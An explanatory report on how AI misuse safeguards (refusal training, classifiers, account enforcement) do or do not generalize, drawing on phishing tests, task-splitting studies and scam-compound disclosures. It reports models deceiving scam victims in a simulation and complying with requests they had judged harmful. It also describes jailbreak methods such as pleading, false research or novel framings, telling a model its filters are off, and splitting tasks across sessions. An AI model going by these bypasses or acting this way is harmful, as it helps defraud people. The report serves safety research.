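# What consumer-harm incidents show about whether AI safeguards generalize

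## How misuse safeguards work and what it means for them to generalize

Companies that offer AI chatbots forbid people to use them for fraud, impersonation, covert propaganda, hacking or weapons. They back these rules with safeguards, which are all the measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm, from training the model to banning accounts. Safeguards against the smaller harms fail fairly often. Reuters reporters asked six leading chatbots for scam emails aimed at older people and got them from all six, mostly after some coaxing.

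A safeguard generalizes if it keeps working in situations other than those its makers built or tested it for. A chatbot that helps a swindler may or may not also help a user who wants to break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus. One view is that a system too weak to stop a simple scam will not stop anything harder. Another is that companies put their strongest protection where the harm would be worst, so a scam is poor evidence about that protection. How much the scam shows depends on which safeguard failed and whether protection against the worse uses relies on the same one.

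### The layers a request passes through

Dave Willner, who led the trust and safety team at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) in 2022 and 2023, described three safeguards to Reuters. Filters check the user's request, the model's training should make it decline harmful requests, and more filters check the answer before the user gets it. *Building safeguards for Claude*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, adds that staff write policies before users send any requests and look for new kinds of misuse afterwards. Suppose a user asks for a fund-raising email from a charity that keeps lonely pensioners company, but the charity does not exist.

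The usage policy defines misuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits phishing, which means using deceptive messages to get money or passwords from people, so it clearly covers the invented charity. But the policy takes effect only through the other layers. It governs how customers use the model rather than banning whole industries, and whether a use is misuse often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a charity exists.

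The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate system that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags those in a defined category of harm. A classifier that reads only requests can catch a user who announces a fraud, if fraud is one of its categories, but the request for the false charity's email reads like the same request from a real charity. Such a classifier can also miss requests within its category. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes harmful requests that became recognizable only once the model had begun to answer.

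*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that a company can reasonably stop or review only a small share of honest traffic, which limits how broad its safeguards can be. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited their use. The newer system flags 0.05%, but even that rate would mean 50,000 flags a day on a service with 100 million daily exchanges. These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Honest requests for persuasive letters are presumably far more common than honest requests that come close to weapons work, so an equally strict classifier for fraud would interfere with many more people's honest requests.

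Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, can draw on more information because the model processes the whole conversation, including any purpose the user has stated. But the model can't check that purpose, and it ordinarily has no record of what the same person asked elsewhere. Its responses also vary by chance. Reuters found that identical requests could bring a refusal in one session and full help in another, so a single refusal or success is weak evidence about a model.

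A classifier on the answer can catch harmful text however innocently the user asked for it, but it can miss an answer that looks harmless by itself and is harmful when read with the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier on the request with one that reads the request and answer together. They counted an attack as a serious hole if it drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such holes in 695,000 queries with the older classifiers and 2 in 226,000 with the newer ones. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four, so the difference could be chance. A later version that needs less computation had five holes in 569,000 queries, which makes the improvement more believable, although the questions had been changed. None of these classifiers would stop the false charity, since the answer is a polite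 letter and the harm lies in what the sender does with it.

Account enforcement means finding and banning users whose overall activity breaks the rules, often after an investigation. It draws on many conversations and details that no single message contains. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI says much of the activity it investigates falls in a "gray zone" of translating, coding and website building that could be innocent or abusive, so it looks for patterns of behavior. Account enforcement might catch the swindler with the false charity after dozens of similar letters under different names. By then the swindler may have sent some of the letters, and the company usually cannot confirm what happened outside its service.

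Investigators also see less when people use a model through another company's product. According to Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, companies that build products on Claude choose whether to pass on identifiers for their own customers, and Anthropic can pinpoint violations more precisely when they do. Stolen access keys make it even harder to tell who the user is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who worked for about three weeks with a key stolen from another organization.

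Limits by region or identity restrict who can use a system, whatever they request. OpenAI, for example, blocks access from North Korea. Regional limits rely on where a connection appears to come from, which users can disguise. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported OpenAI's finding that Russian users had used VPNs to mask their location. Identity checks are harder to get around. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie or a business registration, in a few kinds of use. A swindler with valid ID can still pass, because these checks cannot confirm what someone intends. Trusted access gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

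### Five kinds of generalization

A safeguard can generalize in several ways. It can work on new wording and in new sessions, work against a whole operation as well as single messages, keep working over time after a fix, work across products and companies, and work against other kinds or severities of harm. A safeguard that generalizes in one of these ways may not generalize in the others.

The most basic test of whether a safeguard generalizes is new wording. A model that declines a request should also decline it when it is paraphrased, translated or made in a new conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were rare in their training data. It also cites a public effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many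 current models resist most well-known attack techniques, according to the report, but people keep finding new ones.

Frauds and hacks usually take many requests, so safeguards against them have to generalize from single messages to a whole operation. Task splitting is the division of a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that no one can detect such misuse prompt by prompt, and that a defense has to follow the user across conversations. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect of task splitting by giving nine models two projects, a phishing kit and a simple firebomb, that an expert had already divided into steps. The pass rate (the share of harmful requests that get useful help) was 18.7% when all the steps were in one request, 26% when they came one after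 another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a new session.

Isak and Dressman ran every combination of model, project and delivery 20 times, 1,080 runs in all, and counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of the parts on a checklist. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the steps were spread out, which suggests that the safeguards were recognizing the project less often. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful rise. The averages are also for an attacker with an expert's plan. A less able criminal would probably do worse, while an attacker who picked the weakest model for each step might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

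Giving a monitor the whole history helps only partly. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 transcripts. Their best monitors were good at telling harmful projects that had been split into parts from harmless projects, scoring 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All of them did poorly at flagging the harm after the model first committed to something harmful but before it carried out the goal. The benchmark also measured catches with monitors allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, 200 times the rate of Anthropic's newer classifier, so a real service should expect to catch less.

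A safeguard repair generalizes over time if it lasts and works beyond the example that prompted it. After Reuters reported that Google's Gemini chatbot had produced scam emails, Google retrained it but declined to describe the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had fixed a general weakness or a handful of phrasings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, which results in a game of "cat and mouse" with attackers. Bans can also stop working. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed in October 2024 and had to ban again a year later.

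The people behind "Stop News" also used other companies' tools to make videos, and no single company's safeguards cover all of those tools. When a blocked user moves to another model, account or company, this is called displacement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform and that its organizers may use different models at different stages. A safeguard can therefore work as intended and still leave the total harm unchanged. The least protected option may be a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring its use.

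The fifth kind of generalization, from one harm to another, matters most for the question about the swindler, and it differs from layer to layer. Refusal training and account enforcement apply, at least on paper, to every harm the policy names, but classifiers apply only to their own categories, so a scam email that passes Anthropic's weapons classifiers does not test them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that protection varies widely between types of harmful request. But it also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, meaning a single approach that makes a model comply with most forbidden requests in a category. A trick that defeats a model's refusals over fraud may well defeat its refusals over weapons, because the same training produced both, though for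 weapons the attacker must then get past the classifier too.

### Why refusal training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two influential explanations of why safety training fails. The first is that helpfulness can conflict with caution. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, but refusing a request can go against the first two aims. The second is that safety training covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can carry out kinds of requests that it never learned to decline.

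Wei and colleagues used each explanation to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including all 32 drawn from the companies' own red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the explanations have lasted better.

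Companies weigh helpfulness against caution partly for commercial reasons. Willner told Reuters that they have to balance too much enforcement against too little to keep their products competitive. Stating an educational or research purpose is a typical way to push a model toward helpfulness within a single request, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026). There is some evidence that the two aims can coexist. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models working as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, kept their safety gains through later helpfulness training. But that result is about whether safety persists from one round of training to the next, and a persuasive user can still set the two aims against each other in one conversation.

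Newer work gives more support to the narrow-coverage explanation. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both did about equally well on the training tasks, but safe behavior was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. This implies that more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough.

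The two explanations lead to different expectations about more serious harms. If helpfulness competes with caution, a company can give caution more weight for nerve agents than for marketing copy, so a model that writes a scam letter might still refuse to help with a nerve agent. If safety training never covered a kind of situation, such as a long agent task, the seriousness of the harm offers less protection, because the model does not treat the situation as one that calls for refusal. In some incidents, a model first refuses and then complies after the user pleads. The model had evidently detected the harm, which points to competition between helpfulness and caution.

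Neither explanation fits the fake charity's letter very well. Fundraising letters are dual use, meaning they can serve harmless or harmful purposes, so a model that writes one for a stranger has arguably made no mistake. Better refusal training would not help much, and the case would reveal little about how the model handles an openly dangerous request.

### Incidents as natural experiments

A natural experiment is a real event that changes one condition and so allows a comparison nobody designed. OpenAI banned some accounts in 2025 that it linked to Russian-speaking criminals developing malware. The model refused their direct requests for malware. They then asked for components with ordinary uses, received working code, and probably assembled the pieces elsewhere. The users, their goal and the service stayed the same, but the purpose was less visible in the later requests, so the comparison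 isolates what refusal training was responding to. A ban, a retrained model or a switch to another company's product can allow a similar comparison.

The number of attempts is usually missing, so nobody can calculate a pass rate. Most detailed cases come from abuse disclosures, reports in which a company describes misuse it found on its own service, and the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Undetected misuse is also missing, as are most of the requests that a safeguard stopped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks.

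Incidents also almost never provide a comparison group, which is easier to overlook. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the only misuse it found of its Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The difference may be due to safeguards Anthropic added to Mythos, which greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, but it could also be due to fewer users, higher prices or better concealment. Separating these explanations would require similar people to make similar requests under different safeguards, as Isak and Dressman arranged in their experiment.

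Then there is the question of what the user would have done without the model. Uplift is the extra harm a person can do with the model compared with doing without it. OpenAI wrote of the malicious software developers that it had found no evidence of new capabilities they could not have got from public sources. That is a judgment about a world nobody observed. Brown and colleagues turn a version of the idea into a subtraction:

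Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, and r_weak is the share a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly. The difference is what the strong model adds. On 50 biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time when asked directly and about 51% of the time under task splitting, while the weak model was close to guessing. The weak model's score was low partly because Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong.

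A scam email would be at the other end of that scale. Weak models can write one, so by this measure a leading chatbot adds almost nothing, even if it complies readily. But a gang that emails thousands of people a day may gain speed and volume. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which would include that gain, but a test that scores only correct answers would not measure it.

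## Chatbots that wrote phishing emails aimed at older people

In 2025 Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, used commercial chatbots to plan a simulated scam against older Americans. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* covers six of the chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. The testers also sent some of the emails to older people and counted who clicked, whereas most tests of refusals end once the model has answered.

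### The emails and the volunteers

The reporters used five of the chatbots to write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool people, much as a criminal group might. They left out Gemini's emails because they had too few volunteers to test a sixth chatbot. The 108 volunteers were Californians, recruited through a big retirement community in the south of the state and a computer club for older people in the north. They had agreed to take part in a behavioral study on emails, and each received one to three messages. Anyone who clicked on a link reached a page that explained the study.

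About 11% of the volunteers clicked. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 268 emails led 12 people to click, a success rate of about 4.5% per email. Reuters compared its 11% with a 5.8% success rate from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send test scams to their own employees. But Proofpoint's rate is per email, so the comparable figure for the chatbots' emails is 4.5%, which is slightly lower. The recipients were also very different, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

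No volunteers received emails written by people, so the test cannot show whether the chatbots made the scam more effective. A victim would also have to take several more steps after clicking before losing anything. Still, the chatbots' text fooled some of the people it was aimed at. The click rate among real targets could be higher or lower than in the test. Picking the most persuasive emails probably raised the rate in the test, while volunteers who expected a study on emails may have been more careful than usual.

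The click counts don't support a ranking of the chatbots. Meta AI's emails drew 8 clicks from 91 sent, Grok's drew 3 from 83 and Claude's drew 1 from 22, while 40 emails from DeepSeek and 33 from ChatGPT drew none. If ChatGPT's true rate were 9%, about the same as Meta AI's, 33 emails would still draw no clicks roughly one time in twenty. The emails also used different stories, and the reporters picked them by hand. Even with a larger sample, click rates would measure how persuasive the emails were, not how well the safeguards worked. A chatbot that refused nine requests and then wrote one excellent email would look worse on click rate than one that never refused but wrote badly.

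### Refusals that depended on the wording and the session

When the reporters made clear that they wanted to defraud older people, five of the six chatbots mostly refused. Grok wrote an email appeal for an invented charity, warned against using it in the real world, and suggested, without being asked, making it more urgent.

Small changes to a request often overcame the refusals. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, first declined because the email would be a scam and could cause harm. After a polite plea that gave no reason, it wrote three emails and presented them as ethical fundraising. OpenAI had known for more than two years that its models could help with phishing. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, described that model as useful for drafting phishing emails and said the company had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests.

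ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek also wrote fake messages from the US tax authority or from large banks. All four refused at first but complied when the reporter said the messages were for research. They also gave detailed advice on running a fraud campaign from start to finish.

One request was for an email asking older people to part with their life savings, supposedly for a novelist writing about a scam compound. Claude and Gemini consistently refused. ChatGPT and Meta AI also refused, but minutes later, in new sessions, they wrote phishing emails for the same user. The size of the stated loss may have made Claude and Gemini more cautious, but this was only one scenario, and both complied with other requests. Claude wrote one of the five emails that drew clicks, and Gemini answered a one-line request for a phishing email with a finished one, which it labeled as educational.

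The results also depended partly on chance. Grok refused a request for a life-savings email, then fulfilled the identical request a few minutes later in a new session. Gemini turned down a journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher, but on the same day helped a colleague who asked for a similar email on a researcher's behalf. This inconsistency helps persistent users. If a chatbot refuses nine times in ten and sessions are independent, someone who opens ten sessions has about a 65% chance of getting help at least once. Companies could detect repeated attempts through account enforcement, but a few dozen emails gave them little evidence, so Reuters mainly tested refusal training and whatever filters the companies apply to answers.

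Heiding and Lermen followed up with a more systematic test of 240 interactions. They gave six models ten requests of each of four types: openly malicious requests, requests that cited official research, requests with no stated purpose, and requests with a claim that the safeguards were off. Claude and GPT-5 helped least, and each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time with one or more types of request. The sample for each type was small, and another AI model judged the answers. Some of the requests with no stated purpose were also for messages that an honest relative might want, so writing them was not clearly a mistake.

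### Taking the user's word

Some people who say they are novelists or researchers are telling the truth. Heiding, for example, was a researcher studying phishing. People also have to write the millions of fake phishing emails that Proofpoint's clients send as tests. A chatbot that rejected every such explanation would turn these people away.

Meta AI wrote two emails supposedly for a novel, and both had places for a malicious link. The emails would be just as usable if that explanation were false. A novelist needs an email that will convince the book's readers but doesn't need a template that is ready to send, so the chatbot could have helped a novelist while giving a scammer less to use.

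*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a stated purpose under controlled conditions. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote two versions of each request. Both asked for the same information, but one stated a criminal purpose and the other an educational, creative or research purpose. Models gave more help in response to the harmless-sounding version. Of the factors the researchers compared, only the choice of model had a larger effect on how usable the answers were.

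How much a model should trust such a claim depends on how bad the result would be if the claim were false. A weak assurance may be enough for a charity letter, which a swindler could write without help, but it is not enough for work on a dangerous virus. A model that takes a phishing researcher's word might therefore still refuse a self-described virologist. Whether it would depends on whether training taught it to weigh the possible harm or only to treat research as a good reason to help. The phishing tests can't show which it learned, because every request in them concerned the same kind of harm.

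In one case, DeepSeek complied even though Heiding did not claim any purpose for the email. Heiding told it that its safety filters were off and that it should not refuse. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek first decided not to write the email, then went back and forth, and finally concluded that the instruction required it to produce something. This is an example of the conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm that Wei and colleagues described in 2023.

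### Gemini before and after retraining

Google's retraining of Gemini is close to a before-and-after test. Before the retraining, Gemini wrote a phishing email and advised a reporter on the best hours to send it. Google then said it had added safeguards and that some of the responses had broken its policies, "specifically those generating phishing content." The new safeguards may therefore not have covered advice on timing.

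Reuters gives no results for the same requests after the retraining, so there is no before-and-after comparison. A fair repeat would need many sessions, because a chatbot that complies half the time has a one-in-eight chance of refusing three times in a row. It would also need new wordings, other kinds of scam, and honest charity appeals to check whether Gemini had started refusing those.

Heiding and Lermen's follow-up is the nearest substitute. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that complied, and *Jailbreaking AI Models to Phish Elderly Victims*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that simple techniques worked "pretty well" against Meta's and Google's systems, while ChatGPT and Claude "appeared a bit safer." But neither account says whether the tests came before or after the retraining. If they came after, the retraining did not generalize to new wording. If they came before,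 the results only add to the evidence about Gemini before it was retrained. Heiding and Lermen also reached the models through developer interfaces, which may not have the same filters as the consumer app.

### Phishing pages built from harmless requests

In June 2026 Google sued an alleged criminal group in China that it calls the Outsider Enterprise. The Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) reports that this was Google's first lawsuit over the misuse of Gemini to scam American consumers. Google alleges that the group rents out phishing software for as little as $88 a week, with more than 290 templates that imitate the websites of companies and public agencies. Tutorials allegedly showed users how to go beyond the templates by asking Gemini or another AI system to code a web page. The Outsider software then turned that page into one that steals card numbers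 and passwords.

*Google Sues Chinese Smishing Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, according to Google, Outsider's users framed their requests to Gemini as ordinary programming questions. Reuters reporters, by contrast, usually had to talk a chatbot out of a refusal. If Google's account is right, the requests contained nothing for Gemini to refuse, because many honest shops need the same sort of page. This is task splitting in which the model receives only one harmless piece. Training Gemini to recognize phishing emails would not have prevented it, and it is hard to see how any refusal training could without also blocking honest web designers.

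Google found most of the signs of the operation outside Gemini. It detected more than 1.59 million fraudulent web addresses in the five months to mid-April 2026, and Android users flagged about 55,000 of the group's texts as spam in two weeks. Google also blocked accounts on its Drive storage service that held stolen data. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that a federal judge in New York has barred the group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams. Such an order is hard to enforce against people abroad, who can also switch to a model they run themselves.

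The FBI links the platform to about 3.87 million stolen credit cards and $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023. Gemini's contribution to this is unknown, because the ready-made templates worked without it and neither news report gives the number of sites that contained its code. The case is also easy to miss in a count of AI scams, because *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it as an allegation and groups it with cybersecurity incidents, apart from the 27 entries for scams and impersonation.

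### Tests on later models

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study from the security company F-Secure, is the closest thing to a retest on models from late 2026. Ten models each played a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam. The same model also played the buyer, in four versions ranging from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

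Grok, which had written a scam email for Reuters with no persuasion, refused all 120 conversations in its newer version. The other results for companies in the Reuters test were mixed:

| Model | Conversations it took part in as seller, out of 120 | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 113 | 25 |
| Meta's Muse | 65 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 120 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 120 | 90 |
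| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 119 | 104 |

Opus usually protected the buyer by agreeing to payment on delivery, so a count of refusals would have missed most of its good behavior. Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 conversations. Because the task differed from writing an email, Grok's change may not be purely an improvement over time. Squire tested no Gemini model, so the effect of Google's retraining remains unknown.

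The 61% figure needs careful interpretation because the seller's instructions never used the word "scam" or said that the furniture would not arrive, so a model could think the seller was pushy but honest. In one conversation, Sonnet reasoned that it did intend to deliver. Squire objects that the models judged their own honesty when they should have considered the buyer's risk. The criticism is fair, but some of these models had arguably been given a job that looked innocent, as Gemini had in the Outsider case.

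Other conversations are harder to excuse. Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, gave wary buyers a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and got paid in all of them. In 133 conversations, the seller recognized a possible scam and took the money anyway. Recognizing the scam did help. Buyers paid in 48% of the conversations that went ahead after the seller recognized it, compared with 85% of those where the seller's readable reasoning showed no sign of recognizing it. These payment rates don't predict how people would behave, because the buyers were models that knew they were in a simulation. A model that plays a gullible buyer will also make itself look like a more successful seller.

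Mai and colleagues found much less help for criminals. They graded 20,088 answers from 14 models to requests about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of executives. Of these answers, 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use, and only 5.6% contained ready-to-use material. That share was 22.5% for the two models that had been altered to remove their safeguards.

These figures are compatible with Reuters getting phishing emails from all six chatbots. Mai and colleagues fixed their requests in advance, moved on after a refusal, and counted every answer, including those on difficult matters such as avoiding detection. The Reuters reporters could rephrase a request, start a new session and keep the best result. Their success shows that a persistent user can get phishing emails from these chatbots, but a red-team test like theirs cannot show how often criminals do.

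### Whether a weak safeguard is good enough for phishing

People were writing phishing emails long before chatbots existed, and they send billions of phishing messages a day. A company might reasonably conclude that stricter refusals would annoy many novelists and security trainers while barely slowing criminals. The company would also have the commercial motive that Willner described.

Good evidence supports part of this argument. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 101 people recruited mostly around universities. Personalized emails that AI had researched and written got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same rate as emails by human experts. Ordinary scam emails got clicks from 12%. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and experts could differ by 20 points or more, but nothing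 suggests that the AI wrote better than an expert.

A criminal refused by one chatbot can also switch to a model that is more likely to comply. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested models that anyone can download, with 200 requests for each of four kinds of phishing. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, produced usable phishing emails 89% of the time, while Llama 3.1 produced phishing material far less often. Some models that had been good at identifying phishing still wrote it when asked.

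But the companies seem to have wanted their models to refuse these requests. GPT-5 identified the request as a scam, gave the right reason for declining, and then wrote the emails anyway. A company that had decided to tolerate phishing emails would have little reason to train its model to refuse them. Google called Gemini's phishing email a violation of its policies and retrained the model. These look like unintended failures, which makes them more informative about refusal training in general than a deliberately lenient policy would be.

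The other reply is that chatbots make phishing cheaper. Experts need time to write emails, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. They also cite an earlier simulation in which phishing was so unprofitable that only people very willing to take risks would do it. If that is right, a large fall in costs could draw in many more people. In Squire's simulation, using the models cost about 2.5 cents for each payment of $35 or $70. Chatbots can also translate a scam into other languages and reword it endlessly, which defeats filters that look for known messages. Some criminals evidently find this worthwhile, since three former workers at scam compounds told Reuters that they had used ChatGPT routinely.

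The savings are real, but stricter refusals would not necessarily prevent them, because a user needs only one successful session to get a template that can go to a million people. Personalized fraud is easier to detect because every target requires new research and a new email. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the models never refused to do the research, but a criminal who repeated it for thousands of targets would leave a long trail of similar requests on the company's service. A company that watches for such trails has a reasonable case for leniency over a single email. Without that monitoring, a lenient company would be relying on a safeguard that gave way to "please" to stop the cheapest and most scalable kind of fraud.

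## Scam compounds that used ChatGPT for everyday work

Scam compounds are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal gangs use large numbers of workers at computers to defraud people abroad. The gangs hold many of the workers by force. In 2026 OpenAI described three scam operations it had banned from ChatGPT, all very likely in Cambodia. Reuters had tested what a chatbot would write for a reporter posing as a scammer, while OpenAI's cases show what real scammers asked for. Much of it was translation, advertising and office paperwork.

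### Three operations in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two of the three. In the one it calls "Date Bait", scammers ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. The operation involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, whose own software sent requests to the model. OpenAI divides scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. For the ping, the scammers bought social media ads aimed at men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram.

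Automated software and workers using ChatGPT both handled the conversations on Telegram. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. The final payment, which the scammers called the "kill", was for an invented fee. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data error that didn't exist. That is about $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000. When a man had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

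ChatGPT wrote the ads and many of the messages, and drew the agency's logo. It also helped the scammers connect OpenAI's models to their own software, analyzed their accounts, and translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It produced a daily report listing each target with an estimated "kill" value.

OpenAI first says that Date Bait was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month." Its section on impact is more cautious, saying that the scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. These claims differ because a target may never pay. Both rest mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify those messages, and workers who report to a demanding boss have a reason to exaggerate.

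The scammers in "False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. They advertised at least six fake law firms that offered to recover the losses, impersonated real attorneys, and set up a copy of the FBI's website for reporting internet crime. In their messages, they claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised the work and that clients would owe nothing until they had all their money back. Then they asked for a 15% service fee, a deposit or a consultation fee, and told people to pay in cryptocurrency.

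These scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. Some accounts also made fake attorney registration records, a fake New York State Bar Association membership card, and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking help elsewhere. OpenAI does not say how many victims there were. The scammers' messages suggest that some people lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about the scam, which is outside evidence that it was real.

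The third operation was in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for its scam compounds. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. A worker might build trust through a dating profile, then suggest investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Other workers promised gambling bonuses in return for a deposit, or posed as police officers collecting fines for serious crimes.

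The Poipet network used ChatGPT to write and translate these conversations and to make images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. Users also had it write job ads that promised flights, meals and visas, and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI could not verify mentions of individual victims losing thousands of dollars.

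### How much each request gave away

The scammers' requests ranged from ones that any business might make to ones that were fraudulent on their face:

| Task | What the request would show | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Translating messages, writing ads | Usually nothing | All three |
| Accounts, staff notices, debt records | Nothing, unless the records describe the fraud | Date Bait, Poipet |
| Writing as an invented lover, lawyer or investor | A false identity, which could be fiction | All three |
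| Making passports, bar cards and legal notices | The forgery itself | False Witness, Poipet |

Like the fake charity's letter, a request to translate a friendly message into Indonesian gives a model little reason to refuse. A model trained to refuse such requests would be useless as a translator, and the scammers could use other translation services.

Even a whole conversation can look innocent. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 simulated romance scams. Each ran for seven days, from first contact through building trust, and stopped before any demand for money. None of the filters correctly identified any of the scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, all for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of simulated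 tax scams, in which the scammer makes threats, so it could recognize fraud when the messages contained signs of it.

GPT-4.1 wrote the test conversations, and the filters checked one message at a time. The filters are also tools for outside developers, and OpenAI's investigators have other ways to detect fraud, so the result is not an estimate of how much fraud OpenAI misses on ChatGPT. It does suggest that a better single-message filter would not help much against this kind of scam.

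The scammers' office work sometimes revealed more than their romantic messages did. A report that ranks people by how much the writer hopes to take from them in a "kill" is close to a confession. Some Date Bait users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice, and users at a Myanmar scam center that OpenAI described in 2025 asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. A model should answer a question about the law, but an investigator has good reason to look closer when the question comes from an account that also translates investment offers all day. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these requests triggered an alert.

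The forged documents are a clearer failure. Almost any use of a fake membership card for a real bar association is deceptive, and the few honest users who want one, such as a film crew, could make do with a card marked as a specimen. The request has to describe the document and the finished image shows it, so refusal training, a classifier on the request and a classifier on the image could each have stopped the forgery without any knowledge of the user's other activity.

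How serious the failure was depends on how often the scammers tried, which OpenAI doesn't report. They may have got the card at the first attempt or after fifty refusals, and they may have disguised the request. OpenAI mentions no refusals in any of the three operations, although its February report describes one in a political influence case. The model may have learned to refuse written fraud but seen few examples of forged documents in its safety training. That would fit the narrow coverage Wei and colleagues described, but too few details have been published to tell.

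### What former workers described

People who worked in the compounds describe the same mix of fraud and routine. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Kenyan man named Duncan Okindo said that a recruiter promised him a job in Bangkok, but that he spent four months in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar near the Thai border. He had to pose as a wealthy investor, such as a Texas cattle rancher, and approach American real estate agents. His bosses gave him a day-by-day script for a week of conversation and wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money.

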